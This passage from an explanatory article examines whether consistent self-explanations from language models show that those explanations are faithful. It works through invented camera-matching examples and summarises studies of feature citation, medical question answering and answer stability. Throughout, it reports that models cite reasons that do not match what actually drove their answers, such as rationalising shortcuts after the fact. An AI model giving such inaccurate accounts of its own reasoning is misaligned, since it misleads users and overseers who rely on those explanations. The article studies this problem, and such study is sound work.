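The rankings of the invented cameras from all three prompts contain the same error. They put the sensor above the resolution, although changing the resolution flipped the answer in six of ten reruns and changing the sensor flipped it in only two. Ten reruns per field are too few to be sure that the resolution matters more (p ≈ 0.17 on Fisher's exact test), but the same rates over 30 reruns per field would leave little doubt.

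The three rankings agree on the order of five of the ten pairs of fields. Four of those pairs contain the model name, which is easily the most influential field, and all three rankings order them correctly. All three order the fifth pair, the sensor and the resolution, incorrectly. The rankings are therefore right in four of the five cases where they agree, but those four show only that all three put the most obvious field first.

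Votes for the top three fields are no more reliable. The two fields that appear on two of the lists have an average necessity score of 0.15, compared with 0.30 for the two that appear on only one list.

Such an error could easily arise. A sensor width of 36 mm in one listing and 24 mm in the other looks like a good reason to say "no", whereas 24 and 24.2 megapixels look like the same figure rounded differently. A model that writes plausible reasons would cite the sensor under any prompt, even if its answer depends more on whether the resolutions match exactly.

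### What disagreement proves

Disagreement supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does. If two rankings describe the same decision and put a pair of fields in opposite orders, one of them must have that pair wrong, provided that the two fields are not equally influential. Counting the wrongly ordered pairs in each ranking gives

errors in ranking 1 + errors in ranking 2 = D + 2W

Let D be the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently, and W the number that both order wrongly in the same way. Together, the rankings make D + 2W errors, which is at least D, so at least one ranking has D/2 or more errors.

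The zero-shot and few-shot camera rankings order four of ten pairs differently. If both rankings describe the same decision, at least one of them must get two or more pairs wrong. If the necessity scores give the true order, the zero-shot ranking gets six pairs wrong and the few-shot ranking gets two. These eight errors include one for each of the four pairs on which the rankings differ. The other four come from two pairs that both rankings get wrong, since both put price and sensor above resolution.

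Comparing two rankings shows the share of pairs they order differently (D), but not the share they both get wrong (W). Two identical rankings have D = 0 and could still be wrong about every pair. If the Kendall's tau between two rankings is t, their average tau with the true ranking can't be higher than (1 + t)/2. Higher agreement raises this maximum but doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the camera example, the zero-shot and few-shot rankings have t = 0.2, so the maximum is 0.6, but their actual average is 0.2.

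A similar bound applies to short lists. If two lists of k features share s features, they contain at least k − s wrong entries between them. The zero-shot and chain-of-thought lists of three share only the model name, so they contain at least two wrong entries. They contain exactly two, brand and price, both on the zero-shot list.

This reasoning fails if the prompts changed how the model made the decision, since each ranking could then be faithful to its own run. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even asking for an explanation may have this effect.

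A similar condition applies to comparisons between post-hoc methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between two methods is informative only if they explain the same quantity, with the same baseline and the same kinds of changes to the input. Two common methods that compute different quantities need not agree. The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. This check would also rule out comparing a self-explanation that scores fields with one that scores words.

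Two self-explanations meet the condition if the model writes them in separate copies of the same conversation, after it has answered, and if both requests ask for the same kind of influence. Without the last requirement, the model could rank by necessity in one copy and by sufficiency in the other, and both rankings could be right.

### Features that models cite often

Pawar and colleagues compared how often models cite a feature with how much it influences their decisions. This is a different kind of agreement, because it counts how often the same feature recurs across many inputs and eight models or model settings, all with the same prompt. The table shows Spearman's correlation between a feature's citation frequency and its average scores.

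| Task | Features | Correlation with necessity | Correlation with sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a financial advisor | 18 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Rating the risk of a prompt | 8 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The advisor results are the best evidence that recurrence tracks influence. Financial goals, age and investible assets stood out in both the citations and the tests. In the risk task, models cited attempts to bypass safeguards more often than any other risk that was present, but harmful requests influenced the score most, followed by requests for illegal advice. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the models may emphasise the category that seems most critical or broadest. A shared preference of this sort would make agreement misleading. With only eight categories, a correlation of 0.69 narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level, so the difference between the tasks is uncertain.

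Even the correlation of 0.90 is little evidence that any single explanation is accurate. A model could get a high correlation by citing financial goals, age and assets for every client, as long as those fields matter most on average. For individual clients, the order of the three cited fields had an average correlation of only 0.35 with their necessity scores, and in 58% of the responses an uncited field scored higher than the lowest-scoring cited one. Citation counts are therefore useful for learning which fields generally affect the model's choices, but a client can't learn much from one explanation about why the model chose a particular advisor.

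Similar explanations from different models did not guarantee similar accuracy either. In the risk task, the lists from any two of the three Claude models overlapped by 0.81 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet in 31% of its responses, Haiku 4.5 left out a risk with a higher necessity score than one it cited, compared with 14% for Sonnet 5. The correlation between the stated order of the risks and their necessity scores was 0.01 for Haiku and 0.57 for Sonnet.

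High overlap was also likely by chance, because each prompt contained only three or four risks. Two lists of three risks chosen at random from four always share at least two, and their Jaccard index averages 0.63. If a prompt contained only three risks, the lists must be identical. A risk's measured influence can also differ between models, so two models could give the same explanation even though it is accurate for only one of them.

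### Studies that measure agreement and faithfulness together

A direct test would take many inputs, measure how well the explanations for each input agree, and check whether inputs with higher agreement also have more faithful explanations. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) come closest to this in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*. They asked InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to explain their answers to mathematical word problems and commonsense questions, and obtained several explanations per question by either paraphrasing the question or sampling repeatedly from the same model. They found that explanations that changed less tended to be more faithful.

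The faithfulness test for scores on single words, however, relies on agreement between explanations. Tanneru and colleagues replaced the words that an explanation ranked highest with synonyms, asked for a new explanation, and checked whether the synonyms received the same ranks as the original words. They didn't test whether the model's answer depended on those words. A model that always ranks the same kinds of words highly will pass, and it will also give consistent explanations when the question is paraphrased. Some of the correlation between faithfulness and agreement therefore comes from the design of the test.

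In one example from the paper, the question says that Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and asks how many Steven has. The sample reply gives "peaches" an importance of 60% and the two names 20% each, then answers 28 with 100% confidence. It gives no weight to 11 or 17, although 28 is their sum. An explanation like this could recur under every paraphrase, but replacing 17 with 20 would show that it is inaccurate if the model's answer changed to 31.

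Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. They had each of six models answer 150 medical exam questions ten times. To test faithfulness, they removed the clinical concepts the model had cited, one at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. It changed for only 23% of the cited concepts. The more consistently a model answered a question, the fewer of its cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The correlation was −0.47 across 900 model-question pairs and was negative for all six models.

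This result is about consistent answers, not consistent explanations. It could also arise without any difference in faithfulness. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Two runs will differ in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases, even if nobody removes the cited concepts. For a model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time, the figure is about 10%. Unless the researchers subtract these rates, unstable answers make the cited concepts look influential.

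The study's example seems to contain this kind of noise. GPT-4o-mini cited DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, in a case about a newborn. The syndrome is the model's diagnosis and does not appear in the paper's summary of the case, so there was apparently nothing to remove. The answer still changed, and Bolla and colleagues counted the concept as causal. A paraphrase of the same question also changed the answer.

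Stable answers can have the reverse problem, because removing one of four symptoms that point to the same diagnosis may not change the answer. Bolla and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that models take shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards, but redundant evidence would produce the same pattern.

In a rough comparison of the six models in their table, those with more similar written reasoning between runs tended to have a smaller share of concepts that passed the test (rank correlation −0.81). The overlap between the lists of cited concepts had almost no correlation with that share (−0.06). Six models are too few for either correlation to be significant. DeepSeek-R1 had the least similar reasoning and the highest share of influential concepts, while MiniMax-M2.5 had very similar reasoning and the lowest share.

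### Agreement and faithfulness across datasets

Teofili and colleagues compare different prompts but report their results as averages for each model and dataset. Claude-4.6-Sonnet's rankings agree with each other far less than ChatGPT-5's (a tau of about 0.35 compared with 0.63), although the two sets are about equally faithful. This is evidence against a simple link between agreement and accuracy, but three models are too few to rule one out.

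For each model, the table gives the rank correlation across the ten datasets between average tau and average area under the F1 curve, calculated from the published values for whole fields. A smaller area means more faithful explanations, so if agreement goes with faithfulness, the correlation should be clearly negative.

| Model | All ten datasets | Without FakER |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
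| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | −0.35 | −0.10 |

None of these correlations is significant, since with ten datasets one would have to reach about ±0.65. The second column leaves out the stress test, FakER, because every model has both its lowest agreement and its least faithful rankings there. Without it, higher agreement goes with slightly less faithful rankings for ChatGPT-5 and Llama. For example, ChatGPT-5's rankings agree better on cameras than on products from Amazon and Google (0.79 against 0.56), but they are less faithful on cameras (an area of 0.16 against 0.07). Llama's correlations include the doubtful area of 0.90 for restaurants. Changing it to 0.09 would give correlations of −0.24 and 0.05, which are not significant either.

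These comparisons are crude because the area also depends on how quickly matching drops in each dataset, regardless of the explanation. Comparing individual inputs within one dataset would avoid this problem, as long as the comparison controlled for changed answers and random variation between reruns.

The result could still depend on the choice of faithfulness measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing criteria can rank explanations differently. Most average a measure of fit, while others correlate the predicted and observed responses. Suppose one explanation of the invented cameras gives every field half its necessity score, and a second is off by 0.1 on every field, too high for price and brand and too low for the rest. The first has a correlation of 1 with the necessity scores, compared with 0.97 for the second,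 but its squared errors add up to 0.31, compared with 0.05. A study could therefore find that agreement is associated with faithfulness on one criterion but not on the other.

### Agreement that someone has selected for

Researchers had already seen explanations disagree when they used post-hoc methods, before they began comparing prompts. Krishna and colleagues applied six of these methods to eight predictive models and found that the methods often disagreed. They also interviewed practitioners, 84% of whom said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work, and found no principled way to resolve them.

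*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training a predictive model so that different post-hoc methods give more similar explanations of it. Developers can then control how much the explanations disagree. The paper takes no position on whether such explanations make a model more transparent. Agreement produced this way may be convenient, but it doesn't show that the explanations are accurate, because the training can account for it.

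If a developer tries 20 prompts and keeps the three whose explanations match best, the match does not show that the explanations are accurate, because the three prompts may be near-copies. Giving several prompts the same worked examples would also raise agreement, because the model could copy the same pattern each time. Pawar and colleagues selected their fixed-name prompt for its reproducibility, but they do not count reproducibility as evidence of accuracy.

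### Stable explanations and correct answers

Another line of research uses stability to judge whether the model's answer is right. This use has better support than the claim about faithfulness, though the two are easy to confuse. A question often has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so runs that reach the right answer agree, while runs that make errors tend to give different answers.

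*Cycles of Thought* (2024) applies the idea to explanations. It samples several explanations from the model, gives more weight to those that are logically consistent with the question, and works out how strongly each one supports each answer:

confidence in an answer = sum of (weight of explanation × support for the answer given that explanation)

For the invented cameras, suppose that three explanations have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and support the answer "no" with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Confidence in "no" is then 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.75. The result would be the same even if the explanations cited three different fields, because the calculation uses only how plausible each explanation is and how strongly it supports "no".

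Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, measured only answers, not explanations. Before a question, they added a sentence that was on the same topic but irrelevant to the solution. For example, they began a problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace by saying that many tourists had visited an ancient castle at the weekend. They collected 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, and measured how much the distribution of answers shifted.

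Answers that shifted less were more often correct. Across 16 models, the probability that a correct answer scored as more stable than an incorrect one ranged from 0.60 for school-level statistics to 0.92 for simple arithmetic problems, where 0.5 is chance. Repeating the same prompt was slightly less informative on all six benchmarks, with values from 0.58 to 0.86. The models' stated confidence was close to chance, at 0.49 to 0.54.

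But stable answers can also be wrong, as Wu and colleagues warn. They found a cluster of statistics questions on which the models kept giving the same incorrect answers. They attribute these errors to misconceptions that the models may share from training. Likewise, explanations can agree and still be inaccurate if every prompt leads the model to overrate the same feature.

Written reasoning shows a similar pattern. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, observed that reasoning leading to a correct answer is more robust to paraphrases of the question, and used this to choose between candidate answers. Tanneru and colleagues also found that explanations changed less when the answer was correct.

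A correct answer doesn't imply a faithful explanation. In the medical study, removing a cited concept changed 21% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones. Correct answers were probably more stable and supported by more evidence, so the gap doesn't prove that their explanations were less faithful. But a doctor who trusts a diagnosis because the model keeps repeating it doesn't yet have a reason to trust the symptoms the model lists as its explanation.
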